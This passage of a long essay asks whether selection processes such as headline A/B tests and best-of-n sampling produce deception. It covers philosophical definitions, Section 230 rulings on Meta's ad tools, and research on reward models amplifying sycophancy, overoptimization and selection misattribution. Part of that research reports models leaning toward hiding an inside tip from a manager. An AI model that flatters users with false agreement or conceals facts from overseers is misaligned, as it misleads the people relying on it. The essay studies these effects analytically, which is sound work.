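Thomas Carson offers a slightly wider definition. The deceiver must still cause the false belief on purpose, but doesn't have to believe the claim is false, only to lack the belief that it is true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe and convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. A headline writer who promises an astonishing ending without finishing the video is in the same position as Michael. The gym's copywriter doesn't meet Carson's definition, because the copywriter never meant readers to believe anything about a month.

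On the traditional definition, a line that began as an innocent mistake can become deception once somebody notices that it misleads customers and keeps it anyway. Suppose customer service forwards complaints from people who thought they had paid for a month, and the manager keeps the line because it sells. The manager could say that the aim is sign-ups and the confusion is a side effect. That defence fails if the line sells because of the confusion, since the false belief is then the means of getting the sign-ups. The FTC accused Credit Karma of something close to this.

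### Deception without intent

Biologists need a definition of deception that applies to animals with no intentions about anyone's beliefs. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond.

*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, discusses an influential definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state of the world seem less probable to the receiver, or a false one more probable. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically, and this benefits them and harms the receiver. The definition uses the sender's benefit in place of intent. If misleading others benefits the sender, something such as natural selection will reinforce the signal, so the receiver's error is not an accident.

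Skyrms measures benefit and harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. Some of the gym's customers would not have joined if they had known that the dollar bought only one week. The gym gains memberships it would not otherwise have sold, and these customers pay for something they didn't want. By this definition the offer deceives them, even though nobody planned the deception.

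Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms's formula covers too much. One of their examples can be adapted to headlines. A reader thinks a story is equally likely to be about an actor, a singer or a senator. It is about a singer, and the headline mentions only "a star", which rules out the senator. The reader's probability for "actor", which is wrong, rises from a third to a half, so the headline counts as misinformation under the formula. But the headline is true, and the probability for "singer" rises by the same amount. Under this formula, almost any headline that gives readers only part of the story would be misinformation.

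In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) drop the requirement that the sender benefit, partly because people sometimes tell white lies at their own expense. They call something deceptive if it misinforms and has the *function* of misinforming. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

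A related idea, *functional deception*, covers any signal that persists because it causes false beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it to. To know if this applies to the gym, we need to know why the offer won. "Join for $1" might have beaten its rivals even if every reader had understood it, because a dollar is a low price for a week too. The confusion would then be a side effect, like the heart's thump. If the line's lead disappears once readers understand the terms, it stays in use because it misleads them. The original test cannot distinguish these cases because it measured sign-ups, not beliefs.

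Artiga and Paternotte also require some history of selection. They would at first regard it as a collective error if a mutation suddenly made some animals misuse an alarm call, because the misuse had not spread by misleading anyone. They accept that a recent history can be enough, but say there is no principled way to decide how recent. On their account, an untested draft that misleads is just a mistake. A phrase that writers have copied for years because it wins by misleading readers is clearly functional deception, and a line that has won a single test is a borderline case.

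The philosopher Krstić, who in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits Artiga and Paternotte with helping to change his mind, has used an example even closer to A/B testing than the fireflies. Women in Renaissance Venice took belladonna to enlarge their pupils because it made them more attractive. On one explanation, large pupils attract people because they are a sign of sexual arousal, so the drug worked by giving a false impression. The women knew the drug worked but not why. Similarly, Obama's email staff learned that "I will be outspent" raised the most money but could not tell why.

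Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that "mislead" already covers this, and that calling these women deceivers stretches the word. The distinction matters more than the choice of word. "Misleading" describes what an offer does to readers, whereas "functionally deceptive" adds that the offer stays in use because it misleads them. The company will lose sign-ups if it corrects a functionally deceptive offer, so there will be pressure to bring the misleading version back.

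### Can a selection process intend to mislead?

Zack Davis goes further than the functional accounts. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* follows Skyrms in replacing "intentionally" with "benefiting the sender". Davis has also proposed the term "algorithmic intent" for cases where behaviour is optimized toward a result that nobody consciously pursues.

We can't observe other people's intentions, so we infer them from behaviour. Someone who forgets to carry the one when adding 143 and 28 has made a random mistake, which serves no purpose and is easy to correct. A father who "loses control" and threatens his son may do so mainly when calm discussion isn't getting him what he wants. In that case, we can predict his threats by supposing they have a purpose, even if he sincerely denies it. Davis would likewise call a signal deceptive, in an algorithmic sense, if a process selected it because it made people's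 beliefs less accurate.

Davis imagines a company on trial for fraud because its advertisement falsely promised that a product would disinfect wolf bites. Its lawyer argues that software merely picked the version that sold best, so no human intended to deceive. Davis hopes no court would accept this argument.

The pattern should be visible after a correction. If the gym adopts a clearer offer, sign-ups fall, and the staff then find another wording that produces the same misunderstanding, it becomes hard to call the original line a random mistake. Amazon similarly returned to its old Prime page after sign-ups fell, although its executives knew what they were doing.

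One critic objected that by this standard pale skin "intends" to catch more vitamin D. A defender of Davis replied, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we should attribute goals only where doing so predicts behaviour better than a simpler description does. By that rule we shouldn't attribute a goal to a single A/B test, because "the highest count wins" is enough to predict everything it will do. There is a stronger case for attributing one to a company whose staff keep rewriting and retesting until sign-ups recover.

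It is less clear that the gym would be aiming to mislead. Its procedure selects for sign-ups, and it would switch to an honest line if that sold better. But con artists are after money too, and most would happily take it from someone who understood everything. They are still deceivers in the ordinary sense because they know that the false belief brings in the money. The gym could optimize for sign-ups without anyone there knowing this, so whether it is like a con artist depends on what its staff know or should have worked out.

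### Winning as evidence

Anyone who sees the result of a test has some evidence about whether the winner misleads. In the worked example, 20 percent of variants mislead, and the misleading ones are one standard deviation more appealing on average. With four variants in a test, a misleading variant wins about 47 percent of the time and an honest one about 20 percent. Someone who learns that a variant won should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it misleads from 20 to 38 percent, or lower it to 14 percent if the variant lost.

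A variant's exact appeal is more informative than the fact that it won. In the same example, a variant two standard deviations above the honest average has a 53 percent chance of being misleading, and one three standard deviations above has a 75 percent chance. Real scores are noisy, so these figures are upper limits on what a measured score could show, but a variant that wins by a surprisingly wide margin still deserves more suspicion than one that wins narrowly.

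An analyst who has seen such a result knows more than the copywriter did and has reason to suspect the winning variant. That supports a duty to ask why the variant won before everyone sees it. The duty is light, since it applies to only one variant out of four.

The argument depends on misleading variants being more likely to win than honest ones, which no study has measured for headlines. If misleading variants are less appealing, a win is a sign of honesty. If they are rare, most winners are honest even when misleading variants have the advantage. The argument is therefore stronger for a trial offer, where confusion about the price can directly produce sign-ups, than for a typical headline.

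A simpler reason to check the winner, even if winning is no evidence of deception, is that it will reach everyone after the test. During the test, each version reaches only a fraction of a limited audience, so a mistake in the winner does far more harm than one in a losing variant.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, has given a reason not to judge companies more harshly for testing. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion", the tendency to object more to comparing A and B than to imposing one of them on everyone without evidence. She and colleagues later found that people often object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own.

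A gym manager who never tests anything still has to choose an offer. In the worked example, an effectively random choice would mislead 20 percent of the time. A manager who prefers bold claims could easily exceed 38 percent, the rate at which tested winners mislead. The company would also have no record of a clearer version or how it performed, so nobody could later ask why it rejected that version.

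Companies have some reason to worry about such records. The law firm Venable's commentary *FTC Action Against Credit Karma Underscores That Conversion Cannot Trump Compliance* (2022) infers from the order to keep user research that the FTC relies on test results as evidence of misconduct or bad motive, and calls this potentially worrisome. Some companies will guess rather than test if only testing increases their legal risk.

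Meyer's point is a good argument against treating the test itself as the offence, but it does not excuse someone who ignores a suspicious result. The manager who guesses also has a duty to find out how customers understand the offer, because the version chosen by guessing reaches just as many of them. The manager who tests has more evidence and usually the staff and software to investigate further.

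### Who could have prevented it?

Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone as responsible for it. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the group as a whole. He would ask whether that person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

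For the gym's offer, the answers might look like this:

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | Wrote the line | Knows the terms of the offer; can't foresee the winner | Can reword it at almost no cost |
| Analyst | Reported it as the winner | Sees the size of its lead; may not know the terms | Can raise a doubt but seldom decides |
| Manager | Chose sign-ups as the metric and approved the winner | Knows that sign-ups don't measure understanding | Can change the metric, order a check or reject the winner |
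| Gym company | Published the offer and collects the fees | Has both complaints and test results, often in separate departments | Can correct the offer and repay customers |
| Platform | Supplied the testing tool | Sees results from many advertisers; rarely knows the terms of any one offer | Can warn, screen or refuse |

The copywriter is responsible for the careless wording, but less so for the number of people it misled, because the line would have been dropped after the test if the counts had been slightly different. Knowing that someone else will choose can make a writer careless, and the person choosing may assume that the writer checked the facts. Whoever sets the writers' targets shares the responsibility. Upworthy's quota of 25 headlines deliberately pushed writers past their sensible ideas, which made it more important for somebody to check the rest.

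The analyst is involved only because there is a test. Not knowing the terms of the offer is a reasonable excuse only until the result looks odd, because the analyst could then read the small print in a minute. An analyst who reports a doubt and is overruled has done most of what the job allows.

The manager is usually the most responsible, because the manager controls the metric, which affects every test, while a copywriter affects only one offer. Even without predicting which variant will win, the manager can understand that choosing variants by sign-ups favors any misunderstanding that increases them. A manager who has heard this objection and keeps the metric unchanged has accepted that risk on customers' behalf without asking them.

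The company can owe customers money even if no employee behaved badly. Helen Nissenbaum drew a related distinction in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) between accountability, which means having to answer for what happened, and liability to compensate. She recommended strict liability for faulty consumer software, which means the producer pays even if nobody proves it was at fault. She also listed the problem of many hands and blaming the computer as obstacles to accountability, and saying "the test chose it" is a way of blaming the computer.

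These judgments don't divide a fixed amount of blame. The manager's responsibility for the metric does not reduce the copywriter's responsibility for the words.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn may be unable to predict or control what the machines do, and that it would then be unfair to hold them responsible. Society would have to either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

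An ordinary A/B test is a poor example of this. The staff may be unable to predict which of the four offers will win, but they can read all four beforehand. They therefore have enough control to prevent a misleading winner if they can recognize one. That may be difficult, because people who know the terms well are bad at imagining how a stranger will read them. If the staff asked a reasonable sample of customers how they read the offers and still missed the problem, it might be right to blame nobody. The company could still correct the offer and issue refunds.

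Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology does not create responsibility gaps by itself. Whether anyone is answerable for a machine depends on the arrangements people make when they develop and adopt it. For example, a company creates the gap itself if it lets software publish winning variants automatically instead of requiring a named employee to approve each one.

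### When the tool combines the parts

Reading everything in advance is harder when an advertising platform assembles the variants. An advertiser might supply five headlines, five pictures and four buttons, which software can combine into 100 advertisements. Suppose the headline "Half price this week" refers to last year's treadmill, and one picture shows the new model. Both are accurate in their original settings, but the combination advertises a discount that doesn't exist. The reporting view's central claim, that a person wrote every variant, is no longer true, because people wrote only the parts of this advertisement and perhaps nobody saw the whole.

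American courts have begun to consider whether a platform that supplies such tools is liable. The main obstacle to these lawsuits is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that other people provide, but not for information that the service helped to create or develop. In federal courts in the western United States, a website loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

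Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency scams. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), he alleged that Meta had known about such scams since 2019 and that its tools helped create and target the advertisements. *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* quotes his description of tools that "mix and match" images, videos, text and audio and favor the versions people are more likely to interact with. Meta replied that it had not materially contributed to the content.

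The court let part of the case continue. It found that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked, but had alleged that they affected the advertisements in a way that could "at least potentially" contribute to their illegality. The court was ruling on his allegations before either side had to prove anything, so it did not decide whether Meta's tools actually contributed. It also left open whether recombining an advertiser's own material would be enough, since Forrest's allegations also covered generative AI.

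Two rulings by the same judge on one day in March 2026 may show where the boundary lies. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares the cases, both brought by people who had lost money after seeing fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had supplied the false content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had also generated images and text for the advertisements, and the judge rejected the Section 230 defence at that stage.

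*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes the evidence for Meta's contribution in *Bouck*. A Reuters journalist had asked Meta's tool for an advertisement offering returns of 10 percent a week. The tool wrote one and added new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The judge considered these words Meta's creation, even though it took an advertiser's request to produce them.

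On this reasoning, a platform that only selects and distributes human-written advertisements is legally safer than one that writes them. A tool that recombines human-written parts falls between the two. The judge in *Bouck* read the Forrest ruling as accepting that optimizing an advertisement's appearance for engagement was enough of a contribution, though the ruling itself is worded more cautiously. The treadmill example gives some reason to agree with him, because the software's choice of picture makes the headline false.

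The *Bouck* ruling also dealt with knowledge. To be liable for aiding fraud in California, a company must know about the particular wrong, and knowing that scams are common is not enough. The judge thought a jury could infer such knowledge if advertisements this obviously fraudulent had passed through Meta's review. Meta answered that software did the reviewing. The judge called this answer "confounding", since "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools to screen ads". His reasoning is close to Johnson's reply to Matthias, but both commentaries find it unsatisfying. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* points out that this reasoning penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* objects that the judge hardly examined when a machine's processing counts as a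 company's knowledge.

Despite the plaintiffs' earlier success, the judge dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because a federal law bars state-law suits over false statements of this kind in connection with securities. A separate ruling in July ended two similar cases for the same reason. This obstacle would not arise for most commercial offers, such as a gym's, because they don't involve securities, but it means that these cases will not settle what counts as material contribution. Meta also cannot get a quick answer from a higher court when it loses on Section 230, because an August decision in another case, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), held that the company could not immediately appeal such rulings.

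### Changing the law or enforcing it

US deception law does not generally require intent, so the gym itself could be liable for its offer. Willis notes that legislators left intent out partly because it is hard to prove. But in practice, lawyers often use memos and testimony about intent as powerful evidence that an offer is deceptive, and a company that let a test choose its offer may have no such memos or testimony.

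Willis also argues that courts will struggle to judge personalized offers that keep changing. Courts usually judge specific materials, for instance by showing an advertisement to a sample of consumers and measuring how many it deceives. They can't do that for every version, or recreate the moment when a particular person saw one.

Willis proposes two ways for courts to deal with this without new legislation. First, if customers bought something while holding a false belief about an important fact, courts would presume that the business that profited had caused the belief, unless the business showed that it came from an independent source. Second, courts would treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. Under either approach, the evidence would concern what customers believed rather than which version misled them. Customers who did not know they had bought anything,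 apparently including some Prime members, would count too.

These proposals would also answer the worry that companies might stop testing to avoid creating evidence. The gym would face the same legal risk whether it tested its offer or guessed, so it would have a reason to find out what customers believed. But some customers will misunderstand any offer. Suppose that 3 percent still expect a month after the gym prints "first week" in large letters. Under the presumption, the gym could try to show that those customers had assumed this before they saw the offer. Under the rule against profiting from confusion, that would not be a defence, so courts would need to decide how much confusion is too much. Neither proposal would do much about free headlines, since readers who click on them haven't bought anything.

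Dickinson thinks the existing rules against deception are adequate and the shortage is of enforcement. Reports of online fraud in the United States rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, while the FTC pursued only a few dozen cases a year. His main target is legislation restricting particular technologies, which he argues would burden honest companies while scammers ignored it or found other tools. The FTC Act doesn't allow private individuals to sue, but state consumer laws do. Dickinson would leave more cases to private suits and have the FTC concentrate on four kinds of scheme that such suits rarely reach:

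- operators who move around or work from abroad
- businesses that take small sums from many people
- companies whose websites vary too much for customers to sue as a group
- companies whose contracts require each customer to go to arbitration alone

Willis and Dickinson disagree less than this suggests, because Willis is also asking courts to apply existing law. They differ on whether deception can still be proved in court by the usual methods. For an ordinary A/B test, it usually can. After the gym's test ends, every customer sees the same offer, so a court can show that offer to a sample of consumers and ask how long they think the dollar price lasts. If the gym's software instead keeps assembling different offers for different people, no single version represents the others, and the case for Willis's presumption is much stronger.

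## Is best-of-n sampling the same process?

Software that keeps assembling new offers for different customers leaves no single winner for anyone to examine. Best-of-n sampling has the same difficulty, because it makes a new selection every time someone asks a question. For any one question, though, its steps match those of a headline test closely:

| Step | Headline test | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|
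| Writing | A curator drafts headlines for one story | A language model generates *n* answers to one prompt, the text a user sends it |
| Pool | About four finalists at Upworthy | A handful of answers, or tens of thousands in some experiments |
| Score | Share of visitors who clicked | Number from a reward model |
| Choice | Editors usually publish the top scorer | Software returns the top scorer |
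| Audience | Everyone who sees the story afterwards | The person who asked |

The covariance identity fits best-of-n sampling better than it fits a newsroom. The identity requires independent variants, and drafts by one curator rarely are independent. A language model generates each answer separately, with the same probabilities every time. Best-of-n sampling also has no editor who can override the score.

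Even when the *n* answers are independent, a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all of them, and then it makes no difference which one the software picks. Shapira and colleagues point out that selection also has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. Selection matters most when the model sometimes corrects the user and sometimes agrees.

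### Testing whether selection increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested such cases with quiz questions in which the user also expresses a view. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another version, the model has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

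The researchers first measured how reward models score agreement. For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 answers. Hidden instructions told it to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three publicly available reward models then scored the answers.

The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent. That proportion was similar for all three, although the largest model was about 17 times the size of the smallest. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

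In the second step, the researchers used best-of-n sampling. They sampled *n* answers to each prompt from a different language model, without the hidden instructions, and returned the one with the highest reward. As *n* grew, the share of returned answers that were sycophantic rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

Both groups of prompts went through the same procedure. If picking the top-scoring answer increased sycophancy by itself, the share of sycophantic answers should have risen in both groups. It rose only where the scoring already favoured agreement, which is good evidence for the paper's claim that optimization "can amplify but does not create these biases".

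That claim is about where the bias comes from. Selection can still do harm, because it may give a user a false answer that a single random draw would probably not have produced. The language model generated that answer and the reward model scored it highest, but the user received it because of the selection.

As with the split between prompts, testing could make misleading headlines more common on celebrity stories and less common on stories about tax law. A researcher who averaged over all stories might then find no change and wrongly conclude that testing has no effect.

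### Where a preference for agreement comes from

Reward models learn from people's comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the raters. A rater may choose the answer that agrees with the user because it is kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is rewarding agreement with their own belief. They didn't test this, but a developer could by having different people rate answers to the same prompts.

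In a headline test, the visitors whose clicks are counted are always the same people the headline may have misled, whereas a developer using best-of-n sampling can at least choose raters who know the subject.

The hidden instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the experiment did not control for length or warmth, so some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging style. This is less of a problem for the second step, where the model answered without those instructions, though answers that agree may naturally be warmer.

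Some of the prompts also involve no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing misleads nobody. The reward models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and companies often use much larger ones. The 30 to 40 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current commercial system rewards agreement.

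Average scores also predict the effect of selection only roughly, because the group with the lower average can still have most of the top scores. In this experiment the averages did predict the direction of the change, but they might not with a different reward model or a different *n*.

### Where the match fails

Upworthy's curators knew that clicks decided the winner, and they could watch the counts. A language model receives no information about the reward model while it answers. But if developers have already trained it on similar scores, as they often have, its ordinary answers lean toward what those scores favoured. Comparing the winners with the other answers would then measure only the latest round of selection and understate the scoring's total effect.

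Clicks and reward model scores can also be wrong for different reasons. A click records what a reader did, while a reward model only predicts what raters would choose. It can score a false answer above a true one because raters would prefer the false answer, or because it wrongly predicts that they would.

More visitors reduce the noise in a click count, but scoring an answer a second time doesn't help, because the reward model normally gives the same text the same score. If it overrates long answers, it will overrate them every time, and a larger *n* adds more long answers to the pool.

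Ratings have one advantage over clicks, though. Unlike Upworthy's visitors, raters see the whole text before they choose, so they can reject a text that makes a false claim if they know enough to spot it.

People can also intervene more easily in a newsroom. An editor can read four headlines in a minute and reject the one that wins the test. With best-of-n sampling, usually nobody reads the losing answers, and the user is often the first person to read the winning one. The main decision is therefore the choice of reward model, which someone made long before the user asked the question.

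The largest practical difference is the size of *n*. If Upworthy had divided the views in a median test among 1,000 headlines, each headline would have had about 14 views and 0.2 clicks, and the winner would have been decided almost entirely by chance. Scoring with a reward model requires no visitors, so a developer can score 1,000 answers to one question if the computing time is worth paying for.

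### Quality can rise and then fall

Large values of *n* can make answers worse. The standard demonstration is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then picked the answers that a smaller model scored highest and checked how the gold model rated them.

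As *n* grew, the gold score of the winners first rose and then fell, although the smaller model's own score kept rising. The researchers described the curve with a simple formula. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected and unselected answers, then

gain in gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, the decline is slow. If quality peaks at 100 answers, the formula implies that the winner is no better than a single random answer once *n* reaches about 5 million.

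Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The divergence at *n* = 60,000 is about 10 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for a test of four headlines.

Better reward models delayed the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The decline was not noticeably worse when a larger language model wrote the answers.

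Ordinary noise can't explain why quality falls, because with independent, normally distributed errors the winner's expected quality keeps rising with *n*. The scoring must have some other flaw, such as mistakes concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial example of this. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and gave each a score equal to its true quality, except in a slice at the top, where higher scores went with lower quality. In one version, the slice was only the top 5 percent.

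If a reward model overrates one answer in 20, and an overrated answer always beats the correctly scored ones, the winner will be an overrated answer 19 percent of the time with four draws and 92 percent of the time with 50. A developer who checked the reward model on randomly chosen answers would find it 95 percent reliable, even if most of the answers it selected were ones it had overrated.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which leaves open the possibility that it only falls. In that case, the best policy is to return a random answer.

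### Declines on questions with known answers

Gao and colleagues measured quality by another model's score, and that model could have faults of its own. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided this problem in *From Curiosity to Caution* by using questions with answers they could check, drawn from school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). A small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model picked one.

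| Questions | Best accuracy at any *n* | Accuracy at *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The answer is laid out in tidy numbered steps, but it halves David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and so gives a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. On a different problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

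Someone who trusts the tidy steps will believe something false. If the number matters to that person, the answer is misleading in the same way a headline can be, even if nobody intended it. The fall in accuracy is therefore some of the most direct evidence that stronger selection can give people more misleading content.

Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7 percent is far worse than guessing. Some answers probably lost points because they did not state a choice in the required form, which would annoy a reader but not deceive one. The models were also small and far behind current ones, so a leading system might not decline by the same amount. The result still shows that quality can fall even when it is measured by a test with right and wrong answers instead of a gold model.

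### How large can *n* usefully be?

The answer depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. At the best *n* for each reward model, the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

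The gain grows very slowly. In its simplest form, the rule implies that doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The fitted curves also include a constant, so that exact figure isn't reliable. With the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. In both versions, extra comparisons bring steadily smaller improvements.

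Their theory also implies that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Since the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log *n*, the number of answers to sample should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Sampling fewer leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, while sampling more gives its errors more influence over which answer is chosen.

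Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles the simple task of picking from a series of random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. A headline test could fairly be described the same way. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. But raters who share a misconception all make the same mistake rather than random ones, and collecting more of their ratings would only make the reward model better at predicting that mistake.

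### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of this problem in 2014. In his thought experiment, people choose a future by inspecting descriptions of possible worlds and picking the one that looks best. A hostile superintelligence could design what Armstrong called a "siren world", which passes every inspection while hiding immense suffering.

Armstrong then removes the designer from the argument. If such a world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will include it and rank it near the top because it looks so good. He also describes "marketing worlds", in which nobody has hidden anything terrible. They rank highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector, so they are unlikely to be good to live in.

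This is an early and very general form of the search view. In the second version, nobody intends to deceive, but a search for what looks best still ends with something that only looks good. Someone who holds the reporting view has no reply to this, because a pool of all possible worlds contains every deceptive one, whether or not anybody thought of it.

Real pools are limited, and Armstrong thought this made them safer. A thousand random worlds very probably wouldn't include a siren world. They probably wouldn't include a very good one either, so people who want a better result have to search further and accept more risk. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments is a small, measurable version of the same trade-off.

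A pool of a language model's answers is much less reassuring than a pool of random worlds. The model learned from human writing, so nearly everything it produces, including many of its mistakes, resembles a sensible answer. The laundry answer came first in a pool of only 1,000. But Armstrong's argument doesn't include an estimate of how often the best-looking option is a bad one. If good answers usually look better than bad ones, a moderate search will mostly find good answers, as it did in the rising part of those curves.

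### Does a misleading answer show that the model prefers to mislead?

A misleading answer chosen by best-of-n sampling isn't enough to conclude that the model tends to mislead people. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses the term "selection misattribution" for a closely related error, treating the output as the model's preference when the selection step went against that preference.

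The distinction depends on how language models work. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate step then picks one. Shkolnikov uses the model's "preference" to mean whichever answer has the higher probability before that step.

To demonstrate the difference, Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. Every question can be answered from the log, so one answer is always true and the other false. Anyone can download these models and inspect their probabilities.

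Ordinary sampling discards unlikely options before picking, which often made a false answer impossible. A false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. Shkolnikov then had a random selector, instead of the models, pick "Yes" or "No". The selector picked the false answer about 53 percent of the time, although the models had given the true answer a higher probability in most cases.

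The experiment illustrates the logical point that an observer who sees only the returned answers cannot tell whether the model or the selector is responsible for a false one. The 53 percent is not a finding about language models, because a coin toss between a true and a false answer picks the false one about half the time, whatever the model prefers.

A reward model scores answers by their content rather than choosing at random. If it gives higher scores to agreement, it selects the false answer for agreeing with the user, and that preference comes from the reward model rather than the language model that wrote the answer. Suppose a language model wrongly agrees with a user in 5 percent of its answers and the reward model always scores those answers highest. With 64 draws, at least one answer will wrongly agree 96 percent of the time, so the user would receive a false answer that often, even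 though the language model gives a true one 95 percent of the time.

In that case, the combination of language model and reward model would come close to functional deception, because a preference for agreeing with users keeps sending them false answers. It would fully qualify if the raters preferred agreement because they believed the false answers, since those answers would then be selected for misleading people. If the raters were only rewarding a friendly tone, the false belief is a side effect.

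Asking the language model to explain itself would probably not help. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models played a guessing game in which they had to "secretly choose" one of ten options. They had not yet chosen anything at that point, because each model was in exactly the same state in every run. Once random sampling had added an option to the conversation, the models' later answers matched it about 99 percent of the time, and their explanations were about that option too.

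If the same happens after best-of-n sampling, a model will defend the selected answer as its own with no record of the 63 rejected answers, whereas a headline writer can remember writing the other drafts.

Models may still prefer misleading answers in some cases. Shkolnikov also had the models play an automated trader that has acted on an inside tip and must answer a manager's question about it. Both models leaned more toward hiding the tip when the manager did not already know of it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. These are differences in the models' own probabilities, so sampling cannot have caused them.

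The effect was 59 and 25 points when the question was positively worded, but only 8 and 1 when it was negatively worded. A follow-up experiment could not establish that the manager's beliefs made the difference.

Shkolnikov's experiments cover two models and mostly very short answers, and none of them uses a reward model. When the only answers are "Yes" and "No", a researcher can compare their probabilities. But a long answer can mislead through emphasis or omission, and the same misleading point can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording doesn't show how likely the model is to make that point. A researcher would need to sample many answers without selection, count how many mislead, and compare that share with the share among the answers that best-of-n sampling returns. A high share before selection would point to the language model and its earlier training as the source,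 while a much higher share after selection than before would point to the reward model.

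## What happens when models are trained or chosen by the same kind of test?

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. Developers can also train the model on the winning answers so that it writes more like them. This is called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, an ordinary part of building a language model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) lists Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models whose developers have used this kind of selection in training.

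### Training on the winners

One round has four steps:

1. The model writes *n* answers to each of many prompts.
2. A reward model or an audience picks the best answer to each prompt.
3. The developer throws the other answers away, which is the "rejection" in the name.
4. The developer trains the model on the winners, adjusting its parameters to make each winning answer more probable.

In the last step, training lowers the quantity

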